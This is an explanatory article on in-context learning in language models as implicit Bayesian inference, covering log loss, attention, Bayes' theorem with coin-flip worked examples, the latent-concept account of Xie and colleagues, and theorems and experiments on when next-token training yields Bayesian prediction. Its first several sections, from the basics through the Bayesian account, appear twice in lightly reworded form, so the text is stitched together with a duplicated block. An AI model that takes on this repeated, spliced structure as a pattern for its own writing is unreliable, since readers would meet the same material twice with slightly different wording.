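# In-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference over latent tasks

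## The basics of in-context learning and Bayesian prediction

In-context learning is improvement at a task from information in the prompt, while the model's weights stay fixed. The term is used in research on large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. For example, a model shown three English sentences with their French translations, followed by a fourth English sentence, will usually translate the fourth into French. Researchers still disagree about why this works. One explanation comes from Bayesian statistics, which deals with revising beliefs in light of evidence. In this explanation, the examples are evidence about which task to do, and training has already determined how probable each task is before the model sees any examples.

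### Language models, prompts and in-context learning

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for". If the vocabulary had only four words, a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

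The probabilities depend on the network's weights, the billions or trillions of adjustable numbers that pretraining sets. Developers feed the network a very large amount of text, most of it from the web, and have it predict each token from the ones before. They score each prediction by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text in the toy example continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82; if it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53. If the model gave the next token a probability of one in a thousand, the loss is about 6.9. Jurafsky and Martin describe how the training program averages these losses over a batch of text and changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average, a method called gradient descent. With log loss, the average is lowest when the network spreads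 its probability over all the plausible next tokens in proportion to how likely each one is. Developers of current models then train them further on instructions with good responses, people's preferences between answers, and problems with checkable solutions. The Bayesian account concerns pretraining, where the only objective is to predict the next token.

A prompt is the text that a user gives a model to continue. Asking a question works because answers tend to follow questions in the training data. A prompt can also contain worked examples, called demonstrations. Much of this literature uses an example from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), in which the prompt has three lines: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". On its own, the last line could continue in many ways, such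 as "born", "a" or "the first". After the other two lines, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave the highest probability to "Polish", even though the prompt contains no instruction to name a nationality.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, made in-context learning famous and supplied the terms used to describe it. In the zero-shot setting the prompt holds only an instruction, in the one-shot setting it adds a single demonstration, and in the few-shot setting it holds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no demonstration, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few. The gap between few-shot and zero-shot performance also widened as models grew. The gains are modest on a test like TriviaQA, where an instruction already makes the task clear, and it is fair to ask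 whether they count as learning. The GPT-3 paper, in a passage reproduced in *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, left open whether the model learns a new task from scratch or recognises a pattern from its training.

In-context learning makes no lasting change to the model. Examples seen during pretraining alter the weights, but examples in a prompt alter only the network's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. Jurafsky and Martin point out that whatever the model picked up from the prompt is gone when the conversation ends.

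Most of these models are transformers, the standard architecture for language models according to Jurafsky and Martin. A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Its distinctive operation, attention, carries information from one position in the text to another. From the vector at each position, a layer computes three more: a query, which works like a search term; a key, which works like the label on a file; and a value, which holds the file's contents. To update a position, the layer multiplies that position's query entry by entry with the key at the same position and at each earlier one, then sums the products to get a score for each key. It converts the scores into positive proportions that add up to one and uses them to take a weighted average of the values, so positions whose keys match the query well contribute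 most to the output. Pretraining fixes the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, but the network computes the proportions afresh for every text. This lets a model with frozen weights treat "Marie Curie was" differently after two lines about nationality than after two lines about dates of birth.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior and prediction

Bayesian inference starts from a set of hypotheses about what produced the data. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before any data come in. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that the observed data would have had if the hypothesis were true. The posterior is the probability of each hypothesis given the data, and Bayes' theorem yields it from the other two:

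$$p(\text{hypothesis}\mid\text{data})=\frac{p(\text{data}\mid\text{hypothesis})\;p(\text{hypothesis})}{p(\text{data})}$$

The denominator is the sum of the numerators over all hypotheses and only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. In *Bayesian Updating with Discrete Priors*, notes for a statistics course at MIT, Orloff and Bloom (2014) describe the posterior as the outcome of a tug-of-war between prior and likelihood.

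Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of fair coins and coins that land heads 80% of the time. Someone draws a coin without knowing which kind it is, flips it three times and gets three heads. How likely is heads on the fourth flip?

| Kind of coin | Prior | Likelihood of three heads | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.5³ = 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.196 |
| Biased | 0.5 | 0.8³ = 0.512 | 0.2560 | 0.804 |
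| Total | 1 | | 0.3185 | 1 |

The posterior for the biased kind is 0.2560 / 0.3185, or about 0.80. The answer to the question then follows by averaging. If the coin is biased, the next flip gives heads with probability 0.8; if it is fair, with probability 0.5; and the posterior determines how much each case counts:

$$0.804\times 0.8+0.196\times 0.5\approx 0.74$$

This number belongs to the posterior predictive distribution, which averages the hypotheses' predictions for the next item, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Orloff and Bloom warn students not to confuse prior and posterior probabilities, which apply to hypotheses, with predictive probabilities, which apply to data. The same confusion occurs in discussions of language models. The 0.80 in the table is the probability that the coin is biased, while 0.74 is the probability of a particular outcome on the next flip. The latter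 is lower than the biased coin's 0.8 probability of that outcome because there is still about a one in five chance that the coin is fair.

We can also update one flip at a time, using the posterior after each flip as the prior for the next. Over three heads, the probability of the biased kind rises from 0.50 to 0.62, 0.72 and then 0.80. A tail on the fourth flip would lower it to 0.62, since tails are two and a half times as likely with a fair coin as with a biased one.

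A second way to reach 0.74 shows why a Bayesian computation can be called "implicit". Across all the coins in the bag, three heads in a row have probability 0.3185, as the table shows, and four heads in a row have probability 0.5 × 0.5⁴ + 0.5 × 0.8⁴, which is 0.2361. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.74 again. So a predictor that had only learned how often each sequence of heads and tails occurs, by watching many coins drawn from the bag, would make the Bayesian prediction without storing a prior, computing a posterior or having any internal label for "fair" and "biased". A pretrained language model is in a roughly similar position, having learned from documents instead of coins.

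The bag settles the prior in this example. Where nothing does, a common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every possible chance of heads between 0 and 1 as equally probable. The prediction then reduces to a rule that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace in the eighteenth century:

$$p(\text{next flip is heads})=\frac{\text{heads}+1}{\text{flips}+2}$$

The case of three heads shows where the rule comes from. A coin with chance θ of heads gives three heads in a row with probability θ³ and four with probability θ⁴. Averaged uniformly over θ from 0 to 1, these probabilities are 1/4 and 1/5. Dividing the second by the first, as before, gives a 4/5 chance that the fourth flip is heads, which matches the rule's (3 + 1)/(3 + 2). In effect, the rule adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record, so the predicted chance of heads is 1/2 before any flips and 2/3, rather than 1, after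 a single head.

The two priors agree closely on short runs of heads and part company on long ones:

| Heads so far, with no tails | Next flip heads, two-coin bag | Next flip heads, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

With the two-coin prior, the prediction can never exceed 0.8, because neither kind of coin lands heads more often than that. If someone had slipped in a coin that lands heads 95% of the time, this predictor would settle on "biased" and keep predicting 0.8, however many flips it saw. Statisticians call a prior well-specified when it gives positive probability to the hypothesis that generated the data, and the two-coin prior gives none to the stray coin. The uniform prior covers that coin, and its predictions would eventually approach 0.95. But when the bag really does hold only two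 kinds of coin, the uniform prior predicts less well on average, because it gives probability to coins that are not there. Two predictors can therefore both follow Bayes' theorem exactly and still disagree about the same flips because they started from different priors, so calling a system's predictions Bayesian is not very informative unless the prior is also specified.

### The Bayesian account of in-context learning

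On the Bayesian account, pretraining in effect gives a language model a prior over the tasks that might underlie a piece of text, and the prompt is evidence about which of those tasks underlies the current text. In-context learning occurs when the model's next-token prediction approximates the posterior predictive distribution for that prior and evidence.

In the nationality example the hypotheses are the things a text of this kind might be doing: listing people's nationalities, say, or their occupations, or telling one person's life story. "Albert Einstein was German" fits the first and the third. "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" makes the third much less probable, and the first predicts "Polish" after "Marie Curie was". Xie and colleagues call the hidden variable that separates such cases a concept, and write the model's prediction as

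$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

The integral replaces the earlier sum over two kinds of coin. It weights the prediction each concept would make by that concept's posterior probability. As examples accumulate, the posterior may concentrate on a single concept, and the model then behaves as though it had selected the task. To apply the formula to a language model, Xie and colleagues assume that the model has fitted its pretraining distribution exactly, whereas a real network does so only approximately. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, one pass through the layers of a trained network approximates the mapping from prompt to prediction that Bayes' theorem would define. No one supposes that the network works through the theorem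 line by line.

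## The basics of in-context learning and Bayesian prediction

Large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can improve at a task using information in the prompt, with no change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, if a prompt contains three English sentences with their French translations, then a fourth English sentence alone, the model will usually translate the fourth into French. Researchers still disagree about why this works. One explanation comes from Bayesian statistics, which deals with revising beliefs in light of evidence. On this view, the examples are evidence about which task the prompt calls for, and training has already set the probability of each task before any examples appear.

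### Language models, prompts and in-context learning

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for". With a toy vocabulary of four words, a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

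The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are billions or trillions of adjustable numbers set during pretraining. Developers feed the network an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and have it predict each token from the ones before. They score each prediction by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the next token in the toy example is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82; if it is "that", the loss is about 2.53. If the model gave the next token a probability of one in a thousand, the loss is 6.9. As Jurafsky and Martin describe, the training program averages these losses over a batch of text and then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average, a step called gradient descent. The network therefore minimizes its loss by spreading its probability over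 all the plausible next tokens, in proportion to how likely each one is. Developers of current models add further stages that train the model on instructions with good responses, people's preferences between answers, and problems with checkable solutions. The Bayesian account concerns the first stage, where the only objective is to predict the next token.

A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue. Asking a question works because answers tend to follow questions in the training data. A prompt can also contain worked examples, or demonstrations. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a much-cited case, a prompt with three lines: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and "Marie Curie was". On its own, the last line could continue in many ways ("born", "a", "the first"). After the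 other two lines, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave the highest probability to "Polish". The two examples were enough to convey that the task is to name a nationality, though no line states it.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, made in-context learning famous and supplied the vocabulary for it. In the zero-shot setting the prompt holds only an instruction, in the one-shot setting it adds a single demonstration, and in the few-shot setting it holds as many demonstrations as fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no demonstration, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few. The gap between few-shot and zero-shot performance also widened as models grew. The gains are modest on a test like this, where an instruction already makes the task clear, and it is fair to question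 whether they count as "learning". The GPT-3 paper left open whether the model learns a new task from scratch or recognises a pattern from its training, in a passage reproduced in *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods.

"Learning" here means a temporary change. Examples in a prompt alter only the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to make a prediction, whereas examples in pretraining alter its weights. Jurafsky and Martin point out that whatever the model picked up from the prompt is gone when the conversation ends, and the next conversation has to start again.

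Most of these models are transformers, the standard architecture for large language models according to Jurafsky and Martin. A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Its distinctive operation is attention, which carries information from one position in the text to another. A layer computes three more vectors from the vector at each position, called the query, the key and the value. The query works like a search term, the key like the label on a file, and the value like the file's contents. To update one position, the layer compares its query with the key at that position and at every earlier one, by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the products. It turns these scores into positive proportions that add up to one and averages the values in those proportions, so positions whose keys match the query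 well contribute most to the output. Pretraining fixes the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, but the network computes the proportions afresh for every text. A model with frozen weights can therefore treat "Marie Curie was" in one way after two lines about nationality and in another after two lines about dates of birth.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior and prediction

Bayesian inference starts from a set of hypotheses about what produced the data. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before any data come in. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that the observed data would have if the hypothesis were true. The posterior is the probability of each hypothesis given the data, and Bayes' theorem yields it from the other two:

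$$p(\text{hypothesis}\mid\text{data})=\frac{p(\text{data}\mid\text{hypothesis})\;p(\text{hypothesis})}{p(\text{data})}$$

The denominator is the sum of the numerators over all hypotheses, and it only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. *Bayesian Updating with Discrete Priors* (Orloff and Bloom, 2014), notes for an MIT statistics course, describes the posterior as the outcome of a tug-of-war between prior and likelihood.

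Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of fair coins and coins that land heads 80% of the time. Someone draws a coin, cannot tell which kind it is, flips it three times and gets three heads. How likely is the fourth flip to land heads?

| Kind of coin | Prior | Likelihood of three heads | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.5³ = 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.196 |
| Biased | 0.5 | 0.8³ = 0.512 | 0.2560 | 0.804 |
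| Total | 1 | | 0.3185 | 1 |

The posterior for the biased kind is 0.2560 / 0.3185, or about 0.80. The answer to the question then follows by averaging. If the coin is biased, the next flip gives heads with probability 0.8; if it is fair, with probability 0.5; and the posterior determines how much each case counts:

$$0.804\times 0.8+0.196\times 0.5\approx 0.74$$

This number comes from the posterior predictive distribution, which predicts the next item by averaging the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Orloff and Bloom distinguish prior and posterior probabilities, which apply to hypotheses, from predictive probabilities, which apply to data. Here, 0.80 is the posterior probability that the coin is biased, and 0.74 is the predictive probability of a particular outcome on the next flip. The predictive probability is lower than 0.8 because there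 is still about a one in five chance that the coin is fair.

Updating can also proceed one flip at a time, with the posterior after each flip serving as the prior for the next. Over three heads, the probability that the coin is biased rises from 0.50 to 0.62, 0.72 and then 0.80. A tail on the fourth flip would lower it to 0.62, since a tail is two and a half times as likely with a fair coin as with a biased one.

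The 0.74 can also be calculated without a posterior. Across all the coins in the bag, three heads in a row have probability 0.3185, the total in the table. Four heads in a row have probability 0.5 × 0.5⁴ + 0.5 × 0.8⁴, which is 0.2361. Dividing the second probability by the first gives 0.74 again. So a predictor that had learned how often each run of heads and tails occurs, over a great many coins from the bag, would make the Bayesian prediction without storing a prior, computing a posterior or having any internal label for "fair" and "biased". This is why the Bayesian computation can be called "implicit". A pretrained language model is in a roughly similar position, but it has learned from documents instead of coins.

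The bag settles the prior in this example. Where nothing does, a common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every possible chance of heads between 0 and 1 as equally probable. The prediction then reduces to a rule that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace in the eighteenth century:

$$p(\text{next flip is heads})=\frac{\text{heads}+1}{\text{flips}+2}$$

The case of three heads shows where the rule comes from. A coin with chance θ of heads gives three heads with probability θ³ and four with probability θ⁴. Averaged over all values of θ from 0 to 1, these probabilities are 1/4 and 1/5. Their ratio is 4/5, which matches the rule's (3 + 1)/(3 + 2). In effect, the rule adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record, so the predicted probability of heads is one half before any flips and stays below 1 after a single head.

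The two priors give similar predictions after one or two heads and part company on longer runs:

| Heads so far, with no tails | Next flip heads, two-coin bag | Next flip heads, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

With the two-coin prior, the prediction can never exceed 0.8, however many heads turn up, because no coin in the bag lands heads more often than that. If the bag also held a coin that lands heads 95% of the time, this predictor would settle on "biased" for that coin and keep predicting 0.8, which is too low. Statisticians call a prior well-specified when it gives positive probability to the hypothesis that generated the data, and the two-coin prior fails that condition for the stray coin. The uniform prior covers it, and its predictions would eventually approach 0.95. But the uniform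 prior is at a disadvantage when the bag really does hold only two kinds of coin, because it gives most of its probability to coins that are not there. Two predictors can therefore both follow Bayes' theorem exactly and still disagree about the same flips, so calling a system's predictions Bayesian is not very informative unless the prior is also specified.

### The Bayesian account

On the Bayesian account, pretraining in effect gives a language model a prior over the tasks that might underlie a piece of text, and the prompt is evidence about which task it is. In-context learning happens when the model's next-token prediction approximates the posterior predictive distribution for that prior and evidence.

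In the nationality example the hypotheses are the things a text of this kind might be doing: listing people's nationalities, say, or their occupations, or telling one person's life story. "Albert Einstein was German" fits a list of nationalities and also the start of a biography. "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" makes the biography much less probable, and a list of nationalities leads to "Polish" after "Marie Curie was". Xie and colleagues call the hidden variable that separates such cases a concept, and write the model's prediction as

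$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

The integral plays the same role as the earlier sum over two kinds of coin. It weights the prediction under each concept by that concept's posterior probability. As examples accumulate, the posterior may concentrate on a single concept, and the model then behaves as though it had selected the task. Xie and colleagues equate this formula with a language model's output by assuming that the model has fitted its pretraining distribution exactly, which a real network does only approximately. The network also need not apply Bayes' theorem step by step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a pass through the layers as approximating the mapping from prompt to prediction that Bayes' theorem would define.

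Inference is harder with prompts than with coins because prompts differ from ordinary text. A biography moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation, but ordinary text rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", as a prompt can between one example and the next. Each jump adds noise to the evidence, and the proof by Xie and colleagues concerns the conditions under which the signal within the examples outweighs that noise.

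In the Bayesian account, more parts of the prompt also count as evidence than in a conventional learning algorithm. A post from the Stanford AI Lab describes an experiment on 12 language models and 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, in which researchers replaced the answers in the demonstrations with random ones. An algorithm that learns only from the pairing of questions and answers could not learn the task from such examples. The models lost little accuracy and still did clearly better than with no demonstrations. Replacing the questions with unrelated sentences from news articles lowered accuracy more, by up to 16 percentage points. These results make sense if the questions, the range of answers and the layout all help to identify a task that the model already has from pretraining. This explanation fits less well with another result in the same post, where GPT-3 learned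 an invented task that pairs sports with animals and vegetables with sports, and the answers in the examples did matter.

Xie and colleagues proposed the Bayesian account of in-context learning in 2021, and researchers have contested it since. In *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024), Mao, Liu and colleagues still called the mechanism unclear. They contrasted the Bayesian view, in which the prompt selects a function the model acquired in pretraining, with work in which the model learns a new function from the prompt.

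## Why next-token training points towards Bayesian prediction

The case for expecting Bayesian predictions from a model trained only to predict the next token has five premises:

1. Training text is a mixture over latent tasks: each document has an unobserved task behind it, and the text depends on that task.
2. Expected log loss is lowest when the model's next-token probabilities equal the true ones.
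3. In such a mixture, the true next-token probabilities are the posterior predictive distribution.
4. Training brings the network close to the lowest possible loss.
5. The prompt resembles the training text.

If all five statements hold, the network's answer to a prompt approximates Bayesian prediction. Ortega, Wang and colleagues made the core of this argument in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), two years before Xie and colleagues applied the Bayesian idea to language models. The statements about the lowest loss and the posterior predictive distribution are theorems, but the other three are claims about text, networks and prompts, and any of them could be false.

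### The two theorems

Take a fixed context $c$, the text so far. Let $p(x\mid c)$ be the true probability that token $x$ comes next and $q(x\mid c)$ the model's probability for it. The model's expected log loss splits in two:

$$-\sum_x p(x\mid c)\ln q(x\mid c)=\underbrace{-\sum_x p(x\mid c)\ln p(x\mid c)}_{\text{entropy}}+\underbrace{\sum_x p(x\mid c)\ln\frac{p(x\mid c)}{q(x\mid c)}}_{\text{divergence}}$$

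The entropy measures how unpredictable the next token really is, and the model has no influence on it. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative. To prove this, use the fact that $\ln u\le u-1$, with equality only at $u=1$, and set $u=q/p$:

$$-\text{divergence}=\sum_x p\,\ln\frac{q}{p}\;\le\;\sum_x p\left(\frac{q}{p}-1\right)=\sum_x q-\sum_x p\;\le\;0$$

The sums run over tokens that can occur. The divergence is therefore zero only when $q=p$ for every token, so the true distribution is the unique minimiser.

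With the bag of fair and 80%-heads coins, the true probability of a fourth head after three heads is 0.74. The minimum expected loss is the entropy, 0.572 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). A predictor that ignores the flips and predicts 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.693. One that picks the likelier coin and predicts 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.582, which is 0.010 above the minimum. Averaging over tasks therefore has a lower expected loss than choosing one, but the training signal in favour of averaging can be weak.

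Over a whole corpus, the excess loss is the divergence at each context, weighted by how often that context occurs:

$$\text{excess loss}=\sum_c p(c)\;\text{divergence}(c)$$

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, apply the same split at each position in a sequence. If the source's statistics are the same at every position, the entropy of the next token cannot rise as the context grows, so a well-trained model's loss falls or stays level along the text. They conclude that in-context learning inevitably results from minimising next-token loss, though their proof covers only prompts from the training distribution.

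For the other theorem, write $\tau$ for a task and $p(\tau)$ for the task prior. A next-token probability is the probability of the longer text divided by that of the shorter one, which is how the frequencies of runs of heads gave 0.74:

$$p(x\mid c)=\frac{p(c,x)}{p(c)}=\frac{\sum_\tau p(\tau)\,p(c\mid\tau)\,p(x\mid c,\tau)}{p(c)}=\sum_\tau p(\tau\mid c)\,p(x\mid c,\tau)$$

The last step applies Bayes' theorem and gives the posterior predictive distribution. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, prove the equivalent result for prompts made of example pairs, and also bound how fast the predictor's loss approaches that of the best single concept. Neither theorem involves transformers, attention or gradient descent. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, stress that the theorem defines the best possible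 function, and that whether a given architecture can represent or learn it is a separate question.

### Is text a mixture over tasks?

The mixture premise can always be satisfied mathematically by treating all text as the product of a single task. The posterior then never changes, and the argument reduces to the claim that a good model predicts well, which is why the account can seem trivially true. The premise has content only when someone specifies tasks that differ from one another and persist for a stretch of text. Riechers and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. If every training sequence comes from the same coin, early flips carry no information about later ones and there is nothing to learn in context, but if each sequence has its own coin, the early flips are evidence of that coin's bias.

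The evidence from real text is suggestive. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured the log loss of four open models on web pages and found that it was still falling after about 10,000 characters of context. A hidden variable that stays fixed throughout a document would produce such a fall, because it can be inferred more accurately from a longer text. But they calculate that if this were the whole explanation, text with the variable held fixed would have to be extremely predictable, at less than half a bit per character. Direct dependencies between distant passages would also explain the fall.

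The premise also assumes that each document's task is drawn afresh from a stable population of tasks. If the training data contain only finitely many tasks, a transformer could use either that population or the list of training tasks as its prior, and we can find out which only by experiment.

### Does training get close to the minimum?

Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, divide this premise into two conditions: some setting of the weights must represent the Bayes-optimal predictor, and training must find it. Some architectures cannot meet the first condition. They prove that a model whose predictions don't depend on earlier tokens, however large the model is, cannot in general approximate the Bayes-optimal predictor, because the posterior depends on those tokens.

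A transformer does have access to earlier tokens, but it can still be too small. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested this with sequences of 16 symbols. Each symbol stood for a pair of hidden coordinates that evolved independently, and the table matching symbols to pairs changed with every sequence, so the network had to work out the pairing from the prompt. They measured each predictor's loss after 1,024 tokens in excess of a predictor supplied with the true parameters:

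| Predictor | Excess loss (bits per token) |
|---|---|
| Bayesian, with the training prior | 0.038 |
| Eight-layer transformers, two runs | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Bayesian, with a broader prior that ignores the pairing | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers, two runs | 0.134 and 0.143 |

The small networks' predictions were close to those of a Bayesian predictor with the wrong prior. A network that falls short of the optimum can therefore look as if it is doing Bayesian inference from different assumptions, which makes the Bayesian account harder to refute. The eight-layer networks also trained on more sequences, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

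No one can run this test on natural language, because its true distribution is unknown. A model's measured loss is the sum of the entropy and the divergence, so Scheibner and colleagues can use it only as an upper bound on the entropy. One of their four models did worse than the others, so it was certainly not at the minimum. It was trained on at most a hundredth as much data as any of them. The other three agreed closely on long contexts, but models with similar designs and data may miss the minimum by similar amounts.

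A model with a tiny average excess loss can still make large errors in rare contexts. A divergence of 10 nats is an enormous error, but if it occurs only in contexts that account for one token in 10,000, it adds just 0.001 nats to the average. A prompt listing worked examples in an unusual format may well be such a context.

### Prompts unlike the training text

If a context never occurs in training, $p(c)$ is zero and the loss doesn't constrain the model's prediction. Bayes' theorem may still define a prediction if the mixture gives the context even a tiny probability, but the theorems no longer give us a reason to expect the network to make it.

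Experiments on what networks do then have had mixed results. Genewein and colleagues trained several kinds of network on binary sequences in which the chance of a 1 changed abruptly at unmarked points. The best networks nearly matched exact Bayesian algorithms on sequences like those in training. On sequences up to 16 times longer, their performance drifted from the Bayesian benchmark but did not collapse. When the change points followed a different pattern than in training, networks trained on one of the priors still performed almost exactly like the Bayesian algorithm that assumes that prior, including its errors.

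Large models have predicted unfamiliar prompts better than the argument guarantees. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models long strings of the letters F, Q and V, generated by random processes. They had designed 30 of the 40 processes for the study, so the strings were unlikely to resemble anything in pretraining. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off close to the optimum. Because the researchers chose processes that the models could predict well, the result shows that such generalisation happens, but not how often.

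### Tasks absent from the mixture

A prompt can also look ordinary while its task has zero prior probability. Bayes' theorem multiplies that zero by the likelihood, so the posterior stays at zero however many examples the prompt contains. Even the Bayes-optimal predictor fails here, because it settles on whichever task with nonzero prior probability fits best, as the two-coin predictor does when a coin lands heads 95% of the time.

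Feder and Urbanke checked whether a transformer fails in the same way. They trained it on sequences of 64 symbols with a fixed pairing between symbols and coordinates, then shuffled the symbols in the test sequences, which broke that pairing. Using only the training prior, they calculated that in one setting a Bayesian predictor's excess loss would approach 2.24 bits per token rather than zero. After 1,024 tokens, the excess loss was 2.30 for the Bayesian predictor and 2.31 for the transformer. Agreement on an error this large is better evidence for the Bayesian account than agreement on good predictions, since many methods predict well when the data are easy.

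Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* that if the prior covers a task, some sufficiently long prompt will bring an ideal predictor close to optimal on it, but that a task requiring behaviour unlike anything in the mixture can only be learned by changing the weights. They add that it is hard to say which tasks are new to the largest models. GPT-3, for example, succeeded at the invented task of pairing sports with animals. Presumably no web page contained that exercise, but many pages assign arbitrary labels to categories, so a defender of the Bayesian account can say that the prior covered the broader task.

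### Learning the tasks and recognising the current one

The argument so far treats the distance from perfect prediction as one quantity. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, split it according to what remains to be learned. They consider $M$ documents of $T$ tokens each. A variable $\psi$ holds whatever the documents have in common, such as how frequent each task is, and $\theta_m$ holds what is specific to document $m$. The average loss of the best possible predictor is then

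$$\underbrace{\frac{H(\text{all text}\mid\theta)}{MT}}_{\text{irreducible}}+\underbrace{\frac{I(\text{all text};\psi)}{MT}}_{\text{learning the task distribution}}+\underbrace{\frac{I(\text{document }m;\theta_m\mid\psi)}{T}}_{\text{inferring the current task}}$$

$H$ is entropy, and $I$ is mutual information, the average amount of information one variable gives about another. The irreducible term would remain even for a predictor that was given the task. Every token in the corpus gives information about $\psi$, so the extra loss from having to learn it is spread over all $MT$ tokens and is almost zero per token in a large corpus. Only the current document gives information about its own task, so the extra loss from having to infer the task is spread over just $T$ tokens. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) expresses the two learnable terms as divergences, each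 measuring the extra loss from predicting without knowing one of the variables.

For a mixture of $N$ possible tasks and a prompt of $n$ tokens, Jeon and colleagues show that having to infer the current task adds at most $\ln(N)/n$ nats per token to the prediction loss. With a million tasks, $\ln N$ is 13.8, so over a 1,000-token prompt the added loss is at most 0.014 nats per token. This would explain why a few examples are often enough, because the prompt only has to identify a task that pretraining has already covered. The main analysis assumes that the learner is exactly Bayesian during pretraining too, so it leaves out any error a real network adds.

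Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split any model's expected error in regression with squared loss into two parts. The Bayes-optimal prediction in this setting is the posterior mean of the true function's value. The first part of the error, which they call the Bayes Gap, is the model's squared distance from that prediction, and the second is the posterior variance of the function's value. The cross term is zero because the Bayesian prediction is the average of the true value given the prompt. Better pretraining can shrink the Bayes Gap but not the variance, which only a longer prompt can reduce.

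Both halves appeared in their experiments with a GPT-2-style transformer trained on a mixture of linear and non-linear regression tasks. The Bayes Gap fell as the number and length of training prompts increased. A formula combining the two explained 91% of its variation, while formulas with only one of them explained 3% or less. After a few examples, the test error came close to that of a Bayesian predictor given the right family of tasks. Under the assumptions of their theory, this happens because uncertainty about the family falls exponentially with the number of examples, leaving the slower job of estimating the particular function. They infer that few-shot benchmarks mostly measure how well a model recognises the kind of task.

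They also bound how much the Bayes Gap can change when the inputs in a prompt follow a different distribution from those in pretraining. If the predictors are smooth, the bound grows in proportion to the distance between the two distributions, so a modest mismatch need not ruin the approximation.

### Three meanings of "Bayesian"

The five premises imply that the model's outputs match those of the Bayes-optimal predictor. Researchers also use "Bayesian" for two other claims, one about the network's internal state and one about the training process. Evidence for one of these three claims does not automatically support the others.

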